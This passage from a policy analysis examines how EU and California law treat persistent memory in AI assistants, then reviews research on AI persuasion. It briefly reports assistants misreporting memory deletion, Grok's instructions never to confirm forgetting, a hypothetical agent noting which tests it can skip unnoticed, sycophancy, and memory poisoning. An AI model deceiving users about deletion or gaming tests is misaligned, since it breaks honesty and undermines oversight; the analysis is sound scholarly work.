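- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- its number of registered end-users.

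Memory isn't on the list, but the Commission could consider it under capabilities. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, lets Claude keep its own files between tasks, so it is a tool in the ordinary sense. A model that can keep notes for a month can also work with more autonomy than one that starts each session without any.

The Commission can update these criteria through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament and the member states can block but don't have to pass. Adding memory to Annex XIII would therefore be fairly easy procedurally, but it would be a poor fit because the annex covers models, while memory is a feature of products. This distinction is harder to apply to agents. *Memory as cookies?* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) points to continuing uncertainty over whether an agent should count as an AI system or a general-purpose model under the Act.

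### Rules on change after release

The Act's most useful rules for memory are those for systems that change over time, but they apply only to high-risk systems and won't start before December 2027.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and its providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A log differs from memory because the system doesn't use it to produce later answers. But if the university's software gives an applicant a poor rating in May, nobody can reconstruct the reason without knowing which notes the software had at that time. Article 12 doesn't expressly require systems to log saved memories, but its purpose is to make risks traceable, and a log that left out the memories behind a rating would not do that very well.

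Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose staff reject a few applicants from a certain school, and the admissions software notes that applicants from that school are weak. It gives the next ones lower ratings, staff reject more of them, and the note then appears to have been right.

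It is debatable whether a system with fixed weights can "continue to learn", but the better reading is that it can, because the Act regulates the whole system, including the memory store. The loop in the example works the same way whether the software keeps the bias in its weights or in a text file. A provider that wanted to avoid the duty would argue that only the model learns, and that it stopped learning before release. The Commission could rule out this argument with one sentence of guidance.

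Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of education and employment tools can usually do this themselves. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider planned and documented at the start.

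As a result, adding memory to an existing high-risk system could require a new assessment, while the notes it saves afterwards probably won't. Reassessing a product every time it saved a note would be impractical, but the risk may build up through those notes. A provider can document in advance that its software will keep notes on applicants without knowing what the notes will say.

The Act also gives companies a reason to add memory early. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company might therefore avoid the duties for some time by adding memory to its hiring tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

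Monitoring after release has to deal with gradual changes. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. That could cover several agents sharing one memory store. But when an agent's notes sit on a customer's own servers, the provider may be unable to read them. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks, but a small employer is unlikely to audit an agent's files.

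### The same assistant in three settings

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant with persistent memory, and the software is identical for every customer.

An adult chats casually with an AI assistant every evening, and the assistant remembers the user's divorce, bad sleep and quarrels with a brother. Annex III doesn't list this use as high-risk, so the provider only has to disclose that the assistant is an AI system, mark generated content where the Act requires it, and avoid the practices banned by Article 5. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the companion service Character.AI, finds that entertainment chatbots typically aren't high-risk and so don't need the human oversight required by Article 14. The provider also has no duty under the Act to log events or monitor the assistant after release, unless another rule applies. Providers have the fewest duties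 under the Act in this setting, although it is probably where the assistant learns the most intimate things about its user.

A teenager then uses the assistant as a maths tutor at home. It remembers that the teenager keeps making mistakes with fractions and sets extra exercises. In most cases this isn't a listed use either. The European Commission considered personalised learning in its report, found limited evidence of harm and no incidents, and concluded that tools for independent study mostly don't pose a risk comparable to the listed uses.

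If the teenager's school adopts the assistant to evaluate pupils' work and decide what they study next, that use is on the Act's high-risk list. The assistant's year-long record of each pupil's mistakes is a fairly clear case of profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply. The note about fractions may be word for word the same as the one the assistant saved at home, but the risk class has changed because the school now relies on the assistant's evaluation.

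Finally, an employer uses the assistant to screen job applicants. The Act lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses, and the Commission's review found employment incidents involving CV scanning. An assistant that ranks candidates is high-risk with or without memory. One that only converts CVs into a standard format can be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it started to keep notes such as "changes jobs often" and use them when the same person applied again.

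The provider might try to avoid these obligations by prohibiting customers from using the assistant for hiring. If an employer uses it for hiring anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it may not have expected when it bought an office assistant.

So in these settings, switching memory off would change the assistant's risk class only when the assistant does a minor job within a listed use. It would not change the class for the evening chats, although those are where an adult might become dependent on the assistant.

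### Proposals on AI companions

Critics think the Act misclassifies some systems, mainly AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no legal framework specific to companions, although several general laws may apply.

One proposal is to classify companion and mental health chatbots as high-risk. The Commission consulted the public on the high-risk rules in June and July 2025 and received 547 responses. About a fifth suggested adding uses or areas to Annex III, and these chatbots came up repeatedly. One member state had separately asked whether self-help chatbots belonged in the high-risk class. In its May 2026 report, the Commission didn't list either companion or mental health chatbots. It argued that Article 5 may already cover the most harmful ones, that those with emotion recognition may already be high-risk, and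 that other EU laws add protection. It promised to monitor them closely and gather more evidence.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but the Commission's method may have missed the relevant kind. It relied heavily on a database of 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn mostly from media coverage. Journalists might report a suicide after months of chatbot use, but they almost certainly won't report that someone has slowly stopped seeing friends. The Commission acknowledges that the databases are incomplete and unverified.

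The Commission can't add most AI companions to Annex III by itself, because it can add uses only within the eight existing areas and most companions don't fit any of them. Any use it adds must also be at least as risky as those already listed. Its next annual review of the listed uses was due in 2026, but it doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028, and adding an area would probably need new legislation.

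Consumer groups want a broader change. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, is based partly on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It lists memory among the features that distinguish companions, along with emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability. BEUC wants the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms. Recognising these harms would help with the casual-chat case, where a regulator currently has to find a distorted decision and significant harm. Members of the European Parliament proposed a different measure, a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

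The Commission's own answer is the EU KIDS Act, which it proposed on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social media and video platforms. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying that under the act, chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

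Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes an explicit rule on memory in Article 14 of the proposal, which would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. By default, these systems could not use information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it. The reason, according to Recital 32, is that persistent memory lets a system build up sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Providers would also have to avoid design features that are likely to create emotional dependency. The memory rule restricts a specific feature, and the user's age determines when it applies. Because the rule covers "analysis" as well as information, it should apply to summaries and inferred profiles, not just saved facts.

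Roeingh's main worry about the memory rule is that forgetting can be dangerous. A child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening may need the chatbot to know about them the next day. The safety exception allows for this, but it also works against the rule's purpose. A provider can't tell in advance which remarks will matter for safety, so it has a reason to keep and analyse many of them. The child's most sensitive information could still pile up on a server, even if the chatbot doesn't mention it.

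The rule could also stop an AI tutor from remembering that a pupil struggles with fractions, if the tutor counts as a general chatbot and the default stays on. If the rule covers only "later conversations", a provider might avoid it by keeping a child in one endless conversation.

Roeingh also doubts that providers can predict when attachment will turn into dependency, especially since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal doesn't expressly cover model training, although training can produce the agreeable, empathetic style that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

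*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions whether the proposal fits how children use these products. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers in June 2026, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. These figures support covering general chatbots as well as dedicated companions. Galissaire's earlier article, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026), objects instead that the proposal adds another layer to already dense rules and overlaps with existing and planned law.

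Part of that overlap is with the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Campaigners had hoped it would impose a duty of care on AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings and set up independent ratings of companions, similar to those for car safety. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. A companion that used someone's remembered loneliness to sell a more expensive subscription seems likely to fall under this ban. It is less clear whether the ban would help someone who becomes dependent on a companion without spending more money.

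Other articles would restrict how traders use profiles. Traders could not use profiles to target advertising if they knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor, or if the profiles used sensitive data such as health information. They also could not use profiling to personalise prices in ways likely to harm consumers they knew to be minors or vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

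Neither the KIDS Act nor the Digital Fairness Act is law yet, and Parliament and the member states can still change both. The Commission's preferred option for the Digital Fairness Act included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Act's article on advertising omits it. If a chatbot remembered an adult's recent break-up and used it to choose an advertisement, a regulator would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

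## When memory counts as profiling under data protection law

The GDPR covers nearly everything an assistant stores about its user, because any information about an identifiable person is personal data. Companies have extra duties when they use that information to evaluate someone, and further duties when software makes important decisions about people. These duties depend on what a company does with information, not on whether its system has persistent memory, so the GDPR already regulates much of what worries people about memory without defining it.

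### From a saved preference to a profile

The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR. It covers the automated evaluation of aspects such as a person's health, finances, reliability, interests or behaviour, so saving a fact about someone isn't profiling by itself.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a household budget and tells it to give amounts in euros and skip the jargon. Saving these preferences isn't profiling, because the software is following an instruction and hasn't evaluated anyone. The saved note is still personal data, so the user can ask for a copy of it.

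By April the user has asked three times whether a savings account is really safe, and the assistant saves a new note, "anxious about money, avoids risk". This is profiling, even if the assistant never uses the note again, because the software has inferred something about the user's character from their behaviour. If the user had written "I'm anxious about money" and the assistant had copied the remark, it would be less clear whether this was profiling. Recording what people say about themselves isn't obviously an evaluation, though choosing one remark out of hundreds to remember starts to look like one.

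In June the user asks what to do with an inheritance. Because of the April note, the assistant recommends a savings account and doesn't mention index funds. Legally this is further profiling, since the assistant was already profiling the user in April. But now the user can start to lose money because of it, and they may never find out that the assistant left out index funds.

### When a profile becomes a decision

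Article 22 of the GDPR is much narrower than the definition of profiling. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let people request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

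The EU Court of Justice widened this rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing among other things that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't formally made the decision.

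The same reasoning could apply to remembered traits. If a bank's assistant rates customers from its notes on them, and loan officers nearly always follow the rating, Article 22 probably still applies even though a human signs the final decision.

The ruling is harder to apply to the inheritance because the user makes that decision, though one could argue that leaving out index funds was a decision too. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, repeats the usual tests for a significant effect in its guide to AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The decision must be able to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, in extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them. One cautious recommendation seldom does any of this, though thirty years of them about a pension might.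 Article 22 is poorly suited to an effect that builds up so slowly.

| What the assistant does | Profiling? | Automated decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Saves "amounts in euros, no jargon" | No | No |
| Concludes that the user is anxious about money | Yes | No |
| Leaves index funds out of its advice because of that conclusion | Yes | Probably not |
| Gives a lender a rating that the lender nearly always follows | Yes | Very likely, after SCHUFA |

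### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

Real memories contain a lot of this kind of material. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants, recruited through the site Prolific, had obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR right of access and then donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

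The researchers searched the messages that had triggered these memories for words such as "remember", "save" and "store". Only 84 of the messages, or 4%, contained a request to change the memory. ChatGPT had created the other 96% of the memories on its own initiative. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways ("from now on, call me Sam"), so the true share is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the memories.

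GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified the memories using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing "special category" data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health, beliefs and sexual orientation. Among the 65 people with memories, 91% had at least one containing personal data and 54% had at least one containing sensitive data, most often about health, even though OpenAI's policy is not to save such details unless users ask.

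These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 memories, GPT-4o agreed with the human reviewers on the legal categories 73% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 28% figure also seems far too low legally. A note such as "likes Nirvana" is personal data if it is attached to someone's account, so almost every memory in the study should count. GPT-4o probably counted only names, jobs and similar identifying details.

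The most relevant figure for profiling is the share of memories that described someone's state of mind. GPT-4o put it at 52%, and agreed with the human reviewers 93% of the time on this category. Most of these memories recorded something the person wanted, which may be no more than a preference. Others were more revealing, such as one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

The study covers ChatGPT's saved facts, not the newer system that summarises whole conversations, but it gives some indication of what happens when software processes more messages. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and ran them on a much larger set of messages, including ones from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with personal data rose only slightly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but the total amount of stored information would grow much more.

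### Duties that memory strains

Companies that hold personal data must follow several general principles, whether or not they profile anyone. Memory makes most of these harder to follow.

Under purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specific purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. This is hard to apply to an all-purpose assistant, because "helping with anything" excludes almost no use. Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, describes someone who uses one tool to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget, and then asks it for career advice. Should the blood tests affect the answer? The AEPD advises organisations to divide an agent's memory by task, by case and by user, so that the agent can't use information from one task in another. That works well for a company with separate departments, but it is harder to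 persuade people to accept it in a personal assistant, which they like partly because it connects information across tasks.

Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires, and storage limitation means keeping it no longer than necessary. Memory conflicts with both principles because it saves information in case it is useful later. In an example from the AEPD's guide, a customer service agent stores complaints to handle later ones better. The company has to ask whether the agent needs the earlier customers' personal data for this. Usually it could keep the lesson ("check the delivery address first") and delete the name. The AEPD also recommends fixed retention periods, automatic expiry of unused entries and a way to switch memory off for risky tasks.

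The GDPR also requires companies to collect, by default, only the data they need for each purpose. Companies that switch memory on by default can argue that it is part of the service, but their assistants still work when people turn it off, which weakens that argument.

Accuracy is a bigger problem for inferred traits than for facts. In the study by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as directly supported by the users' own words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because it couldn't see files the users had uploaded. One memory was "Likes Nirvana", but the user had only asked for bands like Nirvana. People have a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but an inference such as "anxious about money" has no correct value to replace it with. The EU Court ruled in 2017 that opinions about someone can be that person's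 data, including an examiner's comments on an exam script.

A wrong trait can also start a feedback loop of the kind the AI Act tries to prevent in high-risk systems and the AEPD warns about in agents. The user with the inheritance keeps hearing about savings accounts, so they keep asking about them, and their questions confirm the note.

Companies generally need explicit consent, or another specific legal ground, to process sensitive data. Since 2022 the EU's Court of Justice has read this category to include information that reveals something sensitive indirectly. In the 2022 case, the name of an official's partner counted as sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. On this reading, a note that someone often asks how to store insulin is health data even if it never mentions diabetes. A general memory setting that is on by default almost certainly doesn't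 count as explicit consent to keep such notes.

The right of access works fairly well for memories stored as text, as the donated histories show. It works less well for profiles stored as numbers, which a user could receive in full and still not understand. The Court ruled in February 2025 that providing a complicated formula doesn't adequately explain an automated decision. It is less clear how much a company has to explain when it only personalises its advice.

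People's right to erasure depends on whether deletion works. Bogen, who leads AI governance work at CDT, reports that deletion was unpredictable in her team's tests. Some assistants deleted a memory on request. In other cases, the assistant's replies suggested that the memory was gone, and revealed only when the assistant was pressed that it still had the information and was withholding it. She adds that the hidden instructions for Grok, xAI's assistant, prohibited it from ever confirming that it had changed or forgotten a memory.

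This evidence is worrying but weak. Bogen doesn't say how many tests were run or how many failed, and a reader who tried to reproduce the result in ChatGPT couldn't. What chatbots say about their own memory is also unreliable. An assistant that says it remembers something may have found it in an old chat the user hadn't deleted, or may be agreeing with a persistent user. Finding out what happened would require inspecting the company's servers, which regulators can do but users can't.

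Memories also contain information about people who never used the product. If someone complains to an assistant about their brother, the brother has rights over the resulting notes, but he is unlikely to know they exist.

### Impact assessments and the count of nine

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it plans to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead. The fine for skipping the assessment can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

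"High risk" is vague, so in 2017 Europe's data protection regulators published nine criteria. A company that meets two of them should usually do an assessment. If each criterion c scores 1 when it is met and 0 when it isn't, the rule is

assess if c₁ + c₂ + … + c₉ ≥ 2

A company that meets two criteria is presumed to need an assessment, but it can skip the assessment if it documents why the risk isn't high. One criterion can also be enough. This trigger is already in use and combines several factors, but memory isn't one of them. The table applies it to a general assistant with millions of users.

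| Criterion | Stateless assistant | Same assistant with persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | Usually not | Yes, if it infers traits |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | Usually not | Usually not |
| Systematic monitoring | No | Arguably |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, because users type it in | Yes |
| Large scale | Yes | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | Only with connected apps | Possibly, if it merges work, health and home |
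| Vulnerable people | If children use it | If children use it |
| Innovative technology | Probably | Probably |
| Prevents people from using a right or service | No | No |

Large consumer assistants count as risky under the test even without memory, because their scale and the highly personal data they handle are enough to meet the threshold. Adding memory raises the score but doesn't change the result. Memory would matter more for a smaller product. A budgeting app with a few thousand users might meet one criterion because it handles financial details, and a second when it starts inferring which users are anxious about money.

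The test can also be too broad. A popular recipe app that records users' nut allergies meets two criteria, health data and large scale, although its assessment could be short.

The test's main weakness is that companies apply it to themselves and don't have to publish the result. The regulator may see an assessment only if it requests one or the company admits that a high risk remains. The AEPD wants companies to look at each use of an agent separately, so the same agent may need an assessment for one job but not for another. It rejects the idea that every agent needs one just because the technology is new. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the national lists of processing that requires an assessment with a single EU list, which could in principle include persistent memory.

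### Memory on the user's own device

Most of the rules discussed so far apply wherever a company keeps the information. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies specifically to people's devices. It is the reason European websites ask about cookies. Article 5(3) requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads what is already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

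Zhang and Zhu argue that this covers AI memory on phones and computers. Their argument has three steps, one for each condition of the rule:

1. The memory consists of information. The rule isn't limited to personal data, so any saved content will do.
2. It sits on the user's own device.
3. The software stores the information and later reads it back.

They add that memory serves much the same purpose as a cookie, which is to recognise a returning user and tailor the service. The argument is plausible, but the exception may greatly limit its practical effect. If someone switches memory on and asks the assistant to remember things, storing them is arguably necessary for a service they requested. That is much harder to argue when a phone memorises instructions by default, or when the assistant infers traits without being asked.

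Zhang and Zhu have reservations about the result of their own argument. Memory on a device can be more private than memory on a company's servers, because the company may never see it. If only on-device memory needs cookie-style consent, companies have a reason to use their servers instead. Consent under the combined rules is also a burden, and they cite research that found 22 separate legal requirements for a valid cookie banner. They suggest that EU legislators extend a proposed exception for explicitly requested services to cover agents' memory.

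Anyone drafting a rule triggered by memory could make the same mistake. A rule that covers any product that "stores information about the user" would treat a locked file on someone's own phone at least as strictly as a profile on a company's server.

### California's approach to inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. An inference such as "anxious about money" plainly qualifies if it is part of a profile. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even those generated internally, although they can keep the algorithm secret. A 2024 amendment adds that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting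 it.

California's law is clearer than the GDPR on access but may be weaker on deletion. The Act lets people delete information that a business collected *from* them, but the business produces inferences itself. If a company reads the Act strictly, a user might be able to delete the budget chats but not the conclusion the assistant drew from them. The GDPR's right to erasure does not distinguish between collected and inferred information.

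California's rules on automated decisions are also narrower. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must tell people beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Those already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a person with the authority to change the result properly reviews it, so the lender in the SCHUFA case might avoid them if its staff did more than approve the score. They don't cover the assistant that leaves out index funds, because it gives advice and doesn't decide whether someone gets a financial service.

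California also requires risk assessments for certain activities, including processing sensitive personal information and some automated profiling of workers, students and job applicants. Memory isn't on this list either. Any one listed activity is enough to require an assessment, which makes the rule more predictable than a test that requires two criteria to be met, but easier to design around.

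### Guidance from regulators and plans to change the GDPR

Regulators have only recently started to write about AI agents with memory. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described as the first guidance this detailed from a European data protection authority. The guide treats memory as a core part of an agent and distinguishes the memory an agent uses for its work from the logs of what it did. Logs help companies trace mistakes, but they can also become a means of staff surveillance. The AEPD wants both kinds of memory to be designed from the start so that people can exercise their rights.

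The guide is for organisations and leaves out private use at home. According to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), the AEPD later advised individuals, in October, not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review what agents have stored in their memory and history. This is sensible, but most people won't do it regularly.

In January 2026, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published what it called early thoughts on agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that they aren't formal guidance. The ICO raises a security problem that privacy rules on consent and deletion don't solve. An attacker might insert false information into an agent's memory, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, and a system that gathers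 a lot of personal data in one place is a more attractive target.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has concentrated on training data. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover collecting data from the internet to train models, which is separate from what an assistant remembers about its user. The EDPB (2026) also promised joint guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, which would be a good place to explain when saved memories amount to profiling.

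Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU supervisor for many of the largest companies. On 4 December 2026, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that agents could access. It called such training a serious intrusion, including for the other people in the conversation, who probably don't know that an agent is reading it. The statement covers only training. An agent that reads the same messages and saves notes for its user raises a similar problem for those people, but the regulator has said only that it will keep looking at agents more widely.

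The GDPR hasn't changed yet. The Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July has a companion that would amend data protection law, but it is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, while making it easier to train AI and updating the rules on third-party cookies (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Keeping the definition matters for memory because the Commission's original proposal would have excluded a company's data from the GDPR if the company couldn't reasonably identify the person, and some companies might have tried to claim this exclusion for profiles stored under a code instead of a name.

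Parliament still has to agree to the proposal, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, looked at more than 1,000 amendments there. Some of the proposed changes could also make existing rights harder to use. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Dash and colleagues used the same right of access to find out what ChatGPT remembers.

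### Where data protection law runs out

On paper, the GDPR already covers much of the harm people fear from AI memory. A company that secretly infers that someone is depressed, stores that inference indefinitely and uses it to sell them things probably breaks several GDPR rules. The GDPR has gaps, but not in cases like this, where stricter rules triggered by memory would add little except paperwork.

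The GDPR doesn't apply to memory that contains no personal data, however much that memory affects what an agent does next. For example, an agent that maintains software may keep notes on which tests it can skip without anyone noticing, and the GDPR doesn't cover those notes if they identify no one. The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities, so someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer can usually let it build up files on the whole family.

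Data protection law may also fail to prevent harm when consent is valid. Suppose a lonely adult reads a clear explanation, agrees to let a companion app remember everything, and can see and delete every entry. The company may have met every requirement of data protection law. If the app then uses what it remembers to become the only one the user talks to, the harm comes from a relationship the user agreed to. The GDPR requires companies to use data fairly, and a bold regulator could try to stretch that principle to cover dependency. But the GDPR was written to give people control over their information, and a user who has that control can still be worse off.

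Enforcement cases are slow, although fines for breaking the main principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Italy's regulator ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to identify a proper legal basis. The Irish commitments took only weeks because the regulator stepped in while the companies were still planning. Regulators can't step in that early with memory in most consumer assistants, which already hold years of conversations.

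## Does memory make AI systems more manipulative?

People who fear that memory will make AI manipulative usually have one of three effects in mind. An assistant that knows a user well might be better at changing their mind. It might agree with them too readily, because it has a record of what they already think. Or the user might find it harder to leave, because they have grown attached to the assistant or don't want to explain their life again to a new one.

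The user whose assistant noted "anxious about money, avoids risk" could experience all three. If a company wanted to sell this person insurance, the assistant could use the note to pick the most frightening argument. If the assistant's training rewarded pleasing people, it could praise the savings account the user already prefers. After two years of this, the user might not want to switch, even to an assistant that gave better advice.

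None of these effects is manipulation in itself. A nurse who remembers that a patient hates needles may be better at persuading them to get a vaccine, and few people would object. The EU AI Act also bans manipulation only when it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But extra influence is easy to abuse, so it matters whether memory provides any. The evidence that it does is fairly strong for agreement and much weaker for persuasion and attachment.

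### Persuasion with a few personal details

Salespeople adjust their pitch to the customer, and memory gives an assistant the information to do the same. The simplest way to test whether this works is to give an AI a few facts about someone and see whether it changes their mind more often than an AI without those facts.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for short, timed written debates. Each person debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

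When GPT-4 had six personal details about the person it was debating, the odds that the person came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people who lacked such details (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher than in those human debates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Humans given the same details were not measurably more persuasive.

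Those figures compare AI with people, though. Measuring what the personal details added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The researchers originally reported a statistically significant difference, but they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage at 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to 128%. The experiment was too small to tell whether the details more than doubled the odds or had no effect.

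*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with the opinions of people who had no persuasive conversation.

The study tested three kinds of personalisation. The first gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The second trained the model on conversations that came with these details and nine demographic and political facts about each person. The third used a separate model, trained on the same kind of data, to pick the reply it predicted would persuade that person most. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

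| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |

For comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8 points. Personal information therefore increased the effect by roughly a twentieth. After the correction, the two studies don't really conflict, because a benefit this small is well within the range Salvi and colleagues found.

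Hackenburg and colleagues also found that where their training and prompting methods made models more persuasive, they made the models' claims less accurate. This is closer to manipulation than anything they found from personalisation, and it doesn't require the model to know anything about the user.

However, demographic facts may be a poor substitute for what a memory contains. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a set of 2024 studies, ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological traits, including personality and moral values. These messages shifted attitudes and intended behaviour in marketing, politics and health. An inferred profile can contain such traits, so it might be more useful to a persuader than someone's age and job. Messages based on it would still have to outperform a good general argument, which personalised messages have struggled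 to do.

### Persuasion over months

Giving a model six facts at the start of a debate is very different from letting it build up a memory over months. After a year, an assistant's notes could record which arguments had failed with someone, whose opinion that person trusted, and when they had just lost a job. An experiment with one conversation can't measure how much these notes would help the assistant persuade them.

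Memory could also help a system prolong its persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion from conversations with GPT-4o remained. A system that kept a record of the earlier conversation could return to the subject and renew the effect before it faded. A stateless system could repeat its arguments, but it would have to start from the beginning every time.

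Researchers have only just begun to study whether memory makes AI systems more manipulative. According to *MERIT* (2026), work on persuasive dialogue has largely used single sessions. The paper introduces a dataset with more than ten years of interactions for each simulated persona, in which random life events change how the persona negotiates. The dataset is useful for building persuasive systems, but simulated personas can't show how much real people would be persuaded. *Talk2AI* (2026) instead provides more than 30,000 turns of real conversation, collected in several waves, which can show how opinions change with repeated contact. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would also need to give some people a system that remembers and others an otherwise identical system that forgets.

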